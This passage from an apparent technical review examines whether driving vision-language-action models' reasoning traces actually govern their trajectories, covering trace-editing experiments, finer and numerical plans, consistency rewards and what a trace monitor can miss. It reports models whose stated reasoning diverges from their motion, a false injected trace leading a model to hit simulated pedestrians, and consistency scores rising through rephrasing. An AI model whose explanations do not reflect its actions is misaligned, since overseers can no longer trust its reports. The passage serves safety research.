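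Other models do respond. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the traces of four models in five ways and measured how far the trajectory moved. Even a harmless rewording can shift a trajectory a little, so they subtract the shift that a paraphrase causes:

Δ = D(τ_edited, τ_original) − D(τ_paraphrased, τ_original)

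D is the displacement between two trajectories from the same model, with the same images and random seed. The table gives Δ for the final position in metres. For scale, the last column shows how far the trajectory shifts if the cameras are blank.

| Model | Trace deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
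| ORION | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 4.92 |
| AutoVLA | 1.54 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 6.08 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 9.44 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 1.65 | 2.09 | 1.97 | 9.26 |

AutoVLA and ORION (whose planner receives a summary vector instead of the text itself) react more to missing text than to wrong text, so the presence of familiar text matters more than its content. Alpamayo 1.5 reacts more to wrong text. Wrong decisions move its final position by around 2 m, but deleting the trace has barely more effect than paraphrasing it. It seems that the model can work out much the same trajectory without the trace, so a correct trace adds little, while a wrong one pulls the car away from that trajectory.

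Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the strongest edit moves the trajectory, on average, only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras does. Blanking the cameras gives a useful baseline for comparing models, but it doesn't show how far the edit should have moved the trajectory. If the edit turns "nudge right" into "nudge left", a shift of 2 m could be enough to follow the new text exactly. If it turns "stop" into "proceed" at 15 m/s, following the new text would move the final position by tens of metres. The averages mix both kinds of edit, so they can't show how closely the model followed the new text.

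They also digitally removed the object that a trace had named as the reason for the manoeuvre, then let the model write a new trace from the edited images. The new traces no longer mentioned the object, but the trajectories didn't always change with them. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's trace changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, yet the two trajectories were nearly the same.

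In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 invented traces while it drove on empty simulated roads. When the trace described a car ahead, the model planned to cover 0.39 m less over the next two seconds, equivalent to gentle braking at about 0.2 m/s². When the trace described accelerating, it planned to cover 0.08 m more. Both changes were in the direction the words suggested. Even a slightly more cautious plan can have a large effect if the model receives the same text at every step, because each new plan starts from a lower speed. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the invented car in the trace, the vehicle had travelled 20 m less.

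The released version of Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same directions but three to five times more weakly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used in Alpamayo 1.5 to improve agreement between trace and trajectory. They also say the newer model has a stronger language model and more training data, either of which could have contributed.

ORION's trajectory changed too, but the meaning of the words had little effect. A trace that made the car slow down reduced the planned distance by 0.437 m on average, and the same words in random order reduced it by 0.429 m. Repeating one word, "depicts", nearly doubled the reduction. In ordinary driving, ORION's words agree with its motion more often than those of either Alpamayo model, probably because both the words and the motion depend on the images. Its trace can therefore describe the plan accurately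 without helping to produce it.

These effects are probably larger in simulation than on a real road, at least for the Alpamayo models. NVIDIA trained them on real video, and the simulated images differ from it, which may have led the models to rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures for these models as upper limits.

The last experiment tested Alpamayo 1.5 with an obstacle in the simulated road and a false trace saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own traces, the model had always stopped. With the false trace, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane, the model stopped every time despite the false trace.

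## Whether finer or numerical wording closes the gap

A more detailed plan could rule out more of the unsafe trajectories. Developers can divide the plan into timed segments, add graded terms such as "gentle", or have the model output numbers for speed, gap or entry time. In most designs the model has to generate these details before the trajectory, so it can get them wrong, and a wrong detail can make the trajectory wrong too.

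### Timed segments

The timed labels of Peng and colleagues can start or end at any tenth of a second in the 6.4-second plan. Even if the speed label changes only once, there are 63 possible times for the change and 20 ordered pairs of different labels, which gives 1,260 possible plans for speed alone.

Peng and colleagues' model predicts timed labels well enough for them to be useful. The version that outputs only trajectories has an average final error of 5.12 m and a collision rate of 2.44%. After further training to write timed labels before the trajectory, the error is 4.66 m and the collision rate is 2.24%. The extra training may explain part of the gain. The comparison also doesn't establish whether the timing helped, because they didn't test a version with one label for the whole horizon.

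Zheng and colleagues tested finer wording with DriveMA by dividing the five-second plan into equal parts and giving each part its own speed label. They kept a single steering label for all five seconds because the model already predicted steering nearly as well as it could.

Splitting the five seconds into shorter intervals makes some plans much clearer. The single label for the car that brakes for two seconds to let a lorry by, holds its speed for one and accelerates for two is "keep". With two labels of 2.5 seconds each, its plan is "decelerate, accelerate". With five one-second labels, it is "decelerate, decelerate, keep, accelerate, accelerate" (if the same thresholds apply to each second), which a reader could recognise as yielding and then speeding up.

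The finer plans are also harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a few patterns account for most cases and high when many patterns are about equally common. If pattern i makes up a share pᵢ of the data, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally common patterns have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3 bits. An entropy of H bits therefore corresponds to 2ᴴ equally common patterns. The last column of the table gives this number.

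| Length of each speed label | Possible patterns | Patterns in the training data | Entropy (bits) | Equally common patterns with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4 | 4 | 1.761 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 s | 16 | 14 | 2.871 | 7.3 |
| 1.25 s | 256 | 122 | 4.453 | 22 |
| 1 s | 1,024 | 221 | 5.100 | 34 |

Going from one label to five multiplies the number of observed patterns by 55, but the equivalent number of equally common patterns by only ten. Drivers rarely switch between braking and accelerating every second, so a few patterns cover most of the data, and many of the 221 observed patterns are probably rare.

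When Zheng and colleagues supplied the correct labels, the final error fell as the segments got shorter, but finer plans brought no such gain when the model had to predict the labels itself. The error then levelled off at about the same value as with a single five-second label. Increasing the model's size from four to nine billion parameters hardly improved the results with predicted labels.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to the larger number of choices and to errors that carry over from one step to the next. If a model got each one-second label right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so the 59% is only an illustration. When some of the labels are wrong, the trajectory follows a partly wrong plan, whereas a single coarse label might have been right.

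The experiment has two important limits. It tested models before reinforcement learning, and rewarding correct labels might have made finer plans more predictable. It also measured only the car's position after five seconds, so a plan gets no credit for putting the car in the right place at three seconds, when the car may be crossing into the next lane.

The best segment length probably depends on the amount of training data as well as the model, because a larger dataset contains more examples of rare patterns. Zheng and colleagues trained on about 77,000 planning samples, while Peng and colleagues had 801,000 training samples with timed labels.

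### What the segments leave open

Even correct one-second labels don't specify how hard the car brakes. A car starting at 15 m/s can follow the labels "decelerate, decelerate, keep, accelerate, accelerate" by braking and accelerating at 0.5 m/s², in which case it slows to 14 m/s and covers 72 m in five seconds. At 3 m/s², it slows to 9 m/s and covers 57 m in the same time.

Timed labels are more useful in the merge from the slip road, because a lane change that begins at 2 seconds rules out entering the lane at 6 or 7 seconds. But the lane change in the example plan that Peng and colleagues give their model lasts 4.4 seconds, and the label doesn't show when in that period the car crosses the line. If the car behind is closing at 10 m/s, crossing two seconds later leaves 20 m less room.

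The plan also leaves the speed after the merge open. Suppose it says "keep speed" until 2 seconds and "accelerate" from then until 6.4 seconds, and the car enters the left lane at 2 seconds, 65 m ahead of the following car. Accelerating at 0.5 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s² both match every label to the tenth of a second. At 0.5 m/s², the gap at the end of the plan is 26 m and the following car is still closing at 7.8 m/s. At 2 m/s², the gap is 40 m and the closing speed is 1.2 m/s.

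### Graded terms

Adding "gentle" and "strong" divides a label into smaller ranges, but the ranges can still be wide. Under Wagner and colleagues' rule, "decelerate slightly" covers decelerations from 0.6 to 2.5 m/s² at low speed. Over five seconds, the two extremes put the car in positions almost 24 m apart.

To keep a car within 1 m of its intended position after five seconds, each grade could span only about 0.16 m/s². Covering the range from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s² would then take 38 grades. English doesn't have that many distinct words for braking and accelerating, and a model would have as much trouble choosing among the grades as it has with fine time steps.

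"Gentle" also describes what passengers feel, which may have little to do with the danger. In the merge at 6 seconds, braking at 0.4 m/s² beforehand raised the deceleration required of the following driver from 3.3 to 14.2 m/s². The plan "slow gently, then merge left" would have fit the most dangerous entry in that comparison.

Some verbal plans and explanations omit numbers that were available when they were produced. In *Impromptu VLA* (2025), a set of open driving data and models, one question gives the car's current speed in metres per second and asks for a plan for the next three seconds. The answer must combine one of four speed words with one of five path words. To generate explanations for SimLingo's training, Renz and colleagues use a program that has access to the current speed, the target speed and the speed limit, but turns them into phrases such as "slow down" or "maintain the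 reduced speed". For a stopped car that needs to get round an obstacle, the phrase is "Wait for a gap in the traffic before changing lanes", which doesn't specify how large the gap must be.

### The merge plan with numbers

The merge plan could instead read "enter behind the first car within 3 s, with at least 50 m to the car behind". If the three seconds start when the first car passes, the wording allows the entry at 2 seconds, which leaves 65 m. It excludes the entries at 6 and 7 seconds, which are too late and leave only 25 m and 15 m.

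The numerical plan still allows some dangerous entries because it doesn't include a speed. Suppose the ego car brakes at 3.2 m/s² as soon as the first car has passed, then moves left 2.5 seconds later. The next car is then exactly 50 m behind it, but that car is doing 30 m/s and the ego car only 12 m/s. The last column of the table gives the braking that the following driver needs with a one-second reaction time.

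| Entry | Speed at entry (m/s) | Gap behind (m) | Fits "yield, then merge left" | Fits the numerical plan | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s, steady speed | 20 | 65 | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| 6 s, steady speed | 20 | 25 | yes | no | 3.3 |
| 7 s, steady speed | 20 | 15 | yes | no | 10 |
| 2.5 s, after braking | 12 | 50 | yes | yes | 5.1 |

Adding "at no less than 20 m/s" excludes the last entry. The closing speed is then at most 10 m/s and the gap at least 50 m, so the following driver never needs to brake harder than 1.25 m/s². This assumes that the following car doesn't speed up and that the ego car doesn't slow down after entering. To allow for hard braking by the ego car, the plan would need a gap of 80 m, according to the RSS formula with the earlier parameters. The plan can state whichever distance its developers choose, but someone has to decide how much risk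 to allow.

The model's sensors also need to cover whatever it puts a number on. The models of Peng and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Renz and colleagues use only forward-facing cameras, so they can't measure the distance to a car approaching from behind. If one of them wrote "at least 50 m to the car behind", the figure would be a guess, and a reader might trust it more than a vague word.

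Tian and colleagues partly avoided the difficulty of measuring distances from images. In DriveVLM-Dual, a separate 3D detector measures the positions, orientations and past paths of road users, and the language model receives these measurements as text. A similar system with rear-facing sensors could base the number on a measurement.

### Systems that use target speeds and gaps

The most direct way to make the motion match the numbers is to compute the path from them. The model that *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests describes the scene, the important objects and the car's intended command, then writes out future speeds and curvatures. A program integrates these values into positions, so the path has to match the numbers apart from rounding. But a plan this detailed is already the trajectory, and a reader would still need to know where the other cars will be to judge the gap.

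SimLingo accepts numbers as instructions. Renz and colleagues trained it with a method called Action Dreaming, which includes target speeds chosen at random between 0 and 35 m/s. A version trained without it reached the stated speed in 19% of cases. Across all types of instruction, the training raised the average success rate from about a quarter to 73%, so the model learned to adjust its motion to the instruction.

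It still failed on more than a quarter of the instructions, and the 20% tolerance on target speeds is loose for a merge. In the merge at 6 seconds, a car told to reach 26 m/s could pass the test at 20.8 m/s. The following driver would then need to brake at about 2.3 m/s² instead of 0.2 m/s².

Another option is to give the numbers to a conventional controller. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, VLM-MPC, in which a vision-language model sets the desired speed and headway for a model predictive controller. Such a controller plans a short stretch of driving, carries out the first step and then plans again. The language model also sets the weights the controller uses to balance its aims, so the controller can probably depart from the desired headway to serve other aims.

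In their own system, Yang and colleagues use the language model to set limits on the controller. They argue that such models classify reliably but are worse at precise numbers, so the model outputs four labels: road surface, weather, time of day and how well artificial light illuminates the road. A fixed mapping converts these labels into values for tyre grip and for how reliably the car can see ahead. The system uses both values to calculate which accelerations and steering angles are safe under RSS, and the controller may choose any action within those limits.

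The label "snow" therefore changes the numerical limits, which "drive carefully" would not do. On a surface where the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 67 m instead of 33 m, and the limits reflect this difference before the car starts to slide.

The system completed every trial in the CARLA simulator and did better than a conventional controller and an earlier one that used a language model. Yang and colleagues tested lane keeping and car following in different weather and light, but not merging. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so if the model mistakes snow for a dry road, the controller will apply limits that are too loose.

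### Plans in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that involve time. One version, signal temporal logic, applies these requirements to measured quantities such as distance and speed. With F for "at some point in this interval" and G for "throughout this interval", the numerical merge plan becomes

F[0, 3] (in the left lane) ∧ G[0, 3] (crossing the line → gap behind ≥ 50 m)

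The first half requires the car to be in the left lane at some point within three seconds. The second allows it to cross the line during those seconds only if the gap behind is at least 50 m. A program can check both halves against a trajectory and a prediction of the other cars' motion. It can also calculate the margin on the gap, which is 15 m for the entry at 2 seconds, −25 m at 6 seconds and −35 m at 7 seconds.

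Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, use such formulas to generate motion. Their planner finds a reference path that satisfies a set of logical rules, then an optimisation program searches for controls that meet the numerical constraints. If it finds a solution, the planned motion obeys the formula, but the real car may deviate if the program's model of the car or its surroundings is wrong. The system has no language model, so someone has to write the formulas.

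Researchers have started to connect the two approaches. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites Logic-VLA, a vision-language-action model conditioned on temporal logic. Conditioning a network on a formula is weaker than solving for a trajectory that satisfies it, because the network can still output a trajectory that violates the formula, as DriveMA did with the word "accelerate".

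Training a model on formal rules doesn't ensure that it obeys them either. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a model that is fine-tuned with symbolic traffic rules and has separate outputs for its reasoning and its controls. It learns the reasoning from reference explanations and the controls from an expert's actions. The controls come from a special token at the end of the input, not from the sentences it writes, so the model could state a rule correctly and still break it.

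Exact rules can also conflict. If no gap of 50 m appears within three seconds, the car can't satisfy both halves of the merge formula, and a strict solver will report that no solution exists. A real driver still has to do something. The gap requirement should then come first, and the car should stay on the slip road. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control* also cites work on ranking such requirements by priority and on finding the plan that violates them least.

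### The case for coarse plans

Most driving models still write short, vague plans, with good reason. A single label such as "decelerate" is easier to predict than a sequence of five, and the DriveMA experiment suggests that the extra detail doesn't help when the model has to predict it itself.

Coarse labels are also easier to learn because each one has many examples. With 77,000 samples and 221 one-second patterns, each pattern has about 350 examples on average. Rare patterns have far fewer, and they may include the unusual manoeuvres for which a detailed plan would be most useful.

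Short plans are also faster to generate and read. Peng and colleagues' model outputs an average of 10 tokens when it writes only a trajectory, and about 85 when it writes timed labels first.

A model can drive well with a coarse verbal plan and evidently doesn't need a more detailed one. Zheng and colleagues report a score of 8.060 for their two-billion-parameter model on Waymo's test of difficult scenes, which scores plans by human preferences. This is higher than all the earlier systems they list, including some that write much longer reasoning. Adding the coarse plan label raised the score only from 7.741 to 7.804, and further training produced the rest of the gain.

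The best argument against exact numbers is that traffic changes after the model has written them. Yang and colleagues run their language model every two seconds and their controller twenty times a second, so the controller acts forty times on each set of labels. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 m in those two seconds. If the plan is "enter at 2.0 s, at 20 m/s, with 65 m behind" and the following driver speeds up, the controller should change the plan. If it had to keep to the stated values, it could not use newer and better information. The faster planner in DriveVLM-Dual can make this kind of change.

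### What a planner needs and what a monitor needs

These are good reasons to keep the plan coarse when it is used to guide the trajectory. The network that produces the trajectory can fill in missing values from the images and past motion, but a monitor that has only the text can't. "Merge left" may be enough for the planner to choose a sensible gap, but the monitor can't determine from it whether the gap is 65 m or 15 m.

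The argument about changing traffic applies to exact targets but much less to limits. "Exactly 65 m" is wrong as soon as the following driver speeds up slightly, whereas "at least 50 m" lets the controller adjust the entry many times without breaking the plan. Yang and colleagues' system already works this way. Its limits stay fixed for two seconds, while its controller can change its action every twentieth of a second.

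A program could also add the numbers to the text after the model has produced the trajectory, by calculating the entry time, speed and predicted gap from that trajectory and the measured positions of other cars. The DriveMA result doesn't count against this, because the model wouldn't have to predict the numbers and they wouldn't influence the trajectory. But the monitor would then rely on measurements of the trajectory rather than on the model's reasoning.

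Even a calculated gap is partly a prediction about another driver. A plan can't guarantee 50 m of space behind the ego car, because the following driver may accelerate. But the plan can make that space a condition for crossing the line, and a monitor with a view of the road behind could check the condition when the car starts to cross.

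## What a match between words and trajectory certifies

A short plan is easy to check. A program applies the labelling rule to the model's planned trajectory and compares the resulting label with the one the model wrote. Language-action consistency is the share of cases in which the two labels match. Developers use this share as a test score and also reward matches during training, which raises consistency a good deal. But a match shows only that the trajectory is one of those the label allows.

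### DriveMA's reward, step by step

DriveMA first learns from recorded driving and then goes through a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same scene several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. On the Waymo data, Zheng and colleagues use 479 samples with trajectories that experts have scored. For each sample:

1. The model writes eight answers, each with a pair of labels followed by five positions.
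2. A program compares each label pair with the correct one. This gives the label reward, R_meta.
3. It scores each trajectory by human preference, which gives the trajectory reward, R_traj.
4. It derives a label from each trajectory and compares it with the label in the same answer. This gives the consistency reward, R_cons.
5. It adds the last two with fixed weights: r = 1.0·R_traj + 0.5·R_cons.
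6. It subtracts the average r of the eight answers from each r and divides by their standard deviation. It does the same for R_meta separately.

Trajectories that score above average become more likely, and those below average less likely. The label reward directly affects only the words of the label, and r affects only the coordinates.

This separation matters because a model can remove a mismatch by changing the motion to fit the word or the word to fit the motion. DriveMA's consistency reward mainly encourages the first, but one network produces both the word and the motion, so the word could still shift indirectly. Consistency was 98.79% with the separated version and 95.95% when Zheng and colleagues instead gave each whole answer a single combined reward.

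### Where "left turn" and "left lane change" count as the same

Before the program compares the stated label with the trajectory, Zheng and colleagues translate both into a coarser set than DriveMA's full labels. They do this because a left turn and a left lane change can be hard to tell apart from the car's path alone. "Left turn" and "left lane change" both become "left", and the right-hand labels merge in the same way. "Straight" and "lane follow" become "forward". Slight shifts, reversing and turning around keep their own categories, as do the four speed labels.

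The first version of Zheng and colleagues' paper describes a direct comparison of labels from a single rule. Both versions report the same main scores, so the later one probably describes the same procedure in more detail.

The coarser set avoids penalising the model for distinctions the program can't make, but it also misses some contradictions. If the model writes "left lane change" and plans a left turn into a side road, the direction matches and the answer gets full marks for the match, even though someone who trusted the label would expect the car to stay on the main road.

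Bends could cause the opposite error. A car following a left-hand bend changes heading much as a turning car does, so geometry alone would suggest "left", while the stated label "lane follow" translates to "forward". Zheng and colleagues don't explain how the program handles this case. It presumably handles most bends correctly, since they are common and the final consistency is nearly 99%.

### The green light again

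The reward corrects the failure at the green light, where the model wrote "accelerate" but planned to stay almost still. DriveMA's rule labels an almost stationary trajectory "stop", which contradicts "accelerate", so only a trajectory that starts moving earns the consistency reward. Over many comparisons, the model learns to give its own label more weight relative to four seconds of standing still.

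Zheng and colleagues show three more scenes of this kind, in which RAP, an earlier planner without a language step, barely moves while DriveMA moves off. In another example, the model wrote that it would turn right but planned a nearly straight path that stopped too early. After training with the consistency reward, its trajectory followed the stated turn. These examples were selected, but they show real errors, and a car that fails to carry out a correct decision can endanger the traffic behind it.

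The reward doesn't determine how quickly the car accelerates. From a standstill, the car travels about 5 m in five seconds at 0.43 m/s² and 25 m at 2 m/s². Both count as "accelerate", so both get the full reward.

### What the ablation supports

Zheng and colleagues also trained versions of the two-billion-parameter model without some of the rewards. Higher preference scores mean that the plans agree more closely with human raters' judgements.

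| Training | Consistency (%) | Preference score, all scenes | Preference score, hardest scenes | ADE over 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 91.31 | 7.893 | 7.189 | 2.774 |
| Trajectory reward | 88.50 | 8.009 | 7.146 | 2.627 |
| Trajectory + consistency | 98.80 | 8.052 | 7.029 | 2.674 |
| Trajectory + label | 91.32 | 8.038 | 7.018 | 2.646 |
| All three | 98.79 | 8.060 | 7.251 | 2.616 |

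Adding the consistency reward has its clearest effect on consistency itself, which rises by 10.3 percentage points without the label reward and by 7.5 points with it. Zheng and colleagues compute the consistency score in the same way as the reward, so the gain shows that the model learned what they trained it to do.

The effect on driving is much smaller. Adding the consistency reward to the trajectory reward raises the overall preference score by 0.043, but lowers the score on the hardest scenes by 0.117 and increases the ADE by 4.7 cm. When the label reward is also present, adding the consistency reward raises the overall score by 0.022 and the score on the hardest scenes by 0.233, and reduces the ADE by 3 cm.

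The sign of the effect on the hardest scenes therefore depends on whether the model is also rewarded for correct labels. This is plausible, because a model that follows its labels more faithfully also follows its wrong labels more faithfully, so consistency should help more when the labels are good. But the two versions also differ by chance, and the table has no repeated training runs or uncertainties to show how large chance differences usually are. The small overall gain is more believable because it appears in both comparisons, but the other differences are weak evidence.

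In the first two rows, adding the trajectory reward alone raised the overall preference score by 0.116, more than any later addition, while consistency fell by almost three points. Human raters apparently preferred the new trajectories even though they matched the stated labels less often. The table has no column for collisions or gaps, so the ablation can't show whether consistency made the car safer in traffic.

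### Alpamayo-R1 and the 37% improvement

In NVIDIA's check, a program converts each answer's planned trajectory into low-level labels, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left". It then parses the sentences of the reasoning trace for the intended behaviour and compares that behaviour with the labels by fixed rules. The reward is 1 if they agree in both the lengthwise and the sideways direction. It is 0 if they don't, or if the program can't extract a recognised decision from the trace.

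*Alpamayo-R1* reports a 37% improvement in consistency from reinforcement learning. This result comes from the half-billion-parameter model, scored on the most likely of six answers per scene. A larger reasoning model graded the traces from 0 to 5, and those grades also served as the reasoning reward.

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
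| No reinforcement learning | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning + consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning + consistency + safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

The 37% is the relative increase in consistency from 0.62 to 0.85, or 23 percentage points. It understates the effect of the consistency reward in one respect, because training the model to write better explanations with the reasoning reward alone had lowered consistency to 0.53. The consistency reward also reduced the ADE by 12% relative to the reasoning reward alone, which is decent evidence that the trace contained useful decisions that the trajectory had not been following.

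Some of the rise may come from changes in wording rather than motion. Unparseable traces count as inconsistent, so a model can raise its score by phrasing its decisions in a way the program recognises. NVIDIA doesn't report how many of the original mismatches were unparseable traces. Even after training, about one answer in six fails the check.

The rate of close encounters rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.2%, when NVIDIA added the consistency reward, though that rise could easily be chance. It fell to 3.7% when NVIDIA added a safety reward, which takes other road users into account and penalises unsafe trajectories. Consistency dropped a little in that last step, so the most consistent version wasn't the safest.

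### When another program does the checking

A consistency score also depends on the program that computes it. Manalu and colleagues used a simpler test than NVIDIA's. They took scenes in which the trace specified a move to the left or right and checked which side of its starting line the car ended up on.

AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the side stated in its verbal plan in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. Alpamayo-R1's did so in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, no better than chance. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo 1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The extra training brought no visible benefit on this test.

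The test is probably too harsh on the Alpamayo models. Their traces often describe a nudge of perhaps half a metre, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up to the right. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories ended about 7 m apart at the median, so many were probably turns, which are much easier to classify. But bends in the two directions should partly cancel out over many scenes, and the median difference for Alpamayo 1.5 was 1 cm. Either the bends obscured the nudges in a sample of this size, or the stated direction carries very little information about the motion.

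NVIDIA's training method may contribute. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes the trajectory as tokens, and the rewards can act on those tokens directly. On the road, a second network, the action expert, produces the trajectory instead. Any agreement between words and trajectory that the language model has learned has to carry over to the action expert, and NVIDIA's consistency score doesn't guarantee that it does.

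### Learning to describe a trajectory

LinkVLA, the model in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, aims for the same agreement without a consistency reward. It divides the area around the car into 5,656 cells and gives each cell its own token, so that a trajectory becomes a sequence of tokens in the same vocabulary as the text. The model learns to predict the trajectory from the images and an instruction, and also to predict the instruction from the images and a trajectory.

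With the second task, LinkVLA's average success at following instructions rose from 81.87% to 87.16%. The largest gain was on instructions to slow down, from 55.86% to 65.57%. Its driving score in the CARLA simulator rose from 89.85 to 91.01. An earlier step, putting words and trajectories into one vocabulary, had raised instruction-following success more, from 70.11% to 81.63%.

Better instruction following brought mixed results on the two maneuvers in "yield, then merge left". The complete LinkVLA succeeded in 60% of merging tests, up from 53.75% for SimLingo, but both models succeeded in only 50% of the tests that required giving way. Every model's score on giving way is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been only about ten such tests.

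Learning to describe trajectories also doesn't train the model to prefer one way of slowing down over another. If gentle and hard braking have the same caption in the training data, the model only has to learn that the caption fits both.

Other designs work on the connection between two separate networks. In *Senna-2* (2026), a vision-language model makes the decision, and an adapter turns it into signals that influence every stage of a separate planner. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) runs the check while the car is driving instead of during training. It points out that the reasoning often describes the car's actions relative to the scene, while the trajectory is only a list of coordinates. To verify "merge behind the lorry", a program therefore needs to know where the lorry is. *Commit2Drive* observes that such data, losses and rewards encourage consistency without guaranteeing it, and that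 guarantees come mostly from rule-based programs outside the model.

### Consistency as the only reward

The best evidence that consistency improves safety comes from a study of driving through roadworks. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to output a short explanation, a steering label (one of five) and a path through the construction zone. In the final round of training, they rewarded correctly formatted answers only for agreement between label and path. Agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%, and the share of paths that ran into an obstacle fell from 11.49% to 7.03%.

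Collisions fell even though no reward covered them, probably because the action the model wrote was often better than the path it planned. In most of the mismatches, it wrote "steer left" or "steer right" but planned to go straight. When cones closed off the lane, steering was often the correct choice, so a path that followed the written action was less likely to hit them. The model could also have reached full agreement by writing "go straight" more often, but that alone wouldn't have reduced collisions.

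Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with explanations from two different annotating models, with and without a list of detected objects to guide them.

| Annotating model | Object list | Consistency before and after (%) | Collisions before and after (%) | Relative fall in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 80.2 → 100.0 | 11.49 → 7.03 | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 79.6 → 99.3 | 10.74 → 7.82 | 27% |
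| Qwen3-VL-32B | yes | 79.2 → 100.0 | 8.39 → 7.43 | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | no | 78.9 → 98.1 | 8.90 → 7.99 | 10% |

Collisions fell in all four cases, so the benefit is probably real. But consistency rose by about 20 points each time, while the fall in collisions ranged from 10% to 39%. The main result is the 39% fall. Before the final training, the versions also had nearly the same consistency but quite different collision rates.

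In the two versions where every path matched its label, at least 7% of the paths still hit something. In some cases the label may have been wrong, and in others the car may have steered in the right direction by the wrong amount. The check uses average curvature, so a path that swings left and then back to the right can count as "go straight" even if it clips a barrier. The labels also leave out speed.

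### Why agreement can't favour the safer trajectory

For a stated label m and a planned trajectory τ, the simplest consistency reward is

R_cons(m, τ) = 1 if L(τ) = m, and 0 otherwise

Every trajectory in S(m), the set that the label allows, gets a reward of 1. A perfect score therefore rules out deviations that change the label, but not deviations within it. If the program compares coarser labels, as DriveMA's does, it also misses deviations between labels it has merged.

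In the earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, two answers might both say "decelerate", with the car reaching the crossing at 49 km/h in one and stopping just short in the other. If their trajectory rewards are 4 and 8, the consistency reward adds 0.5 to each under DriveMA's weights, giving 4.5 and 8.5. Training then subtracts the average, which leaves −2 and +2, the same as without the consistency reward, so the preference for stopping comes entirely from the trajectory reward.

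The consistency reward can penalize the safer trajectory if the label is wrong. Suppose the model's reasoning misses a pedestrian, so it writes "keep", but the trajectory, which also depends on the images, brakes in time. Braking contradicts the label and loses up to 0.5 points, while continuing at the same speed loses none. The trajectory reward should normally outweigh this, as long as it scores braking more than 0.5 points higher.

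A match also doesn't show that the words produced the motion, since both may follow from the images. AutoVLA usually ended up on the side its trace stated, but its trajectory changed more when the text was missing than when it was wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* calls the agreement that current training methods aim for "necessary but insufficient" for faithful reasoning, because an explanation can reach the right action through steps unrelated to that action.

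How much a match certifies therefore depends on the label. A match on "stop" limits the planned movement to less than two metres, whereas a match on "decelerate" fits both trajectories at the crossing.

### Where the pressure towards safe gaps comes from

Only a reward that takes other road users into account can train the model to leave an adequate gap. NVIDIA's trajectory reward has three terms: distance from the human driver's path, a penalty for collisions, and a penalty for jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). The collision term has only two values, so a trajectory that misses another car by 20 cm gets the same result as one that misses it by 20 m. The consistency reward has a similar limitation. The distance term favours the gap the human driver left, but it penalises leaving more room just as much as leaving less.

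DriveMA's trajectory reward on the Waymo data comes from human preferences, which may well penalise a merge that cuts in too closely, though 479 samples can't contain many merges. For the NAVSIM benchmark, Zheng and colleagues use the benchmark's combined score, which has a separate component for time to collision. This component can score one "decelerate" trajectory higher than another according to how close the car comes to other traffic. It is calculated from the trajectory and the positions of the other vehicles, so it would be the same if the model had written no label.

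## Which unsafe deviations a monitor of the trace cannot detect

Suppose a pedestrian is walking onto a crossing and a driving model writes "keep speed since the road ahead is clear". A monitor that reads the trace and can see the crossing can raise an alarm before the car acts on the plan. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* lists this kind of runtime cross-check among the benefits of reasoning in text. But if the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and then brakes too late, the text contains no error for the monitor to find.

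### Faults that show up in the text

For *Drive the Thoughts*, two researchers used video of each scene to assess 150 traces that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in NVIDIA's simulator. They accepted a trace if its claims matched the scene, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasons supported the manoeuvre. Fifty traces failed. Of these, 43 included a claim that the scene didn't support, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent (a few failed in two ways). In one failed trace, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane. In another, it proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was coming the other way.

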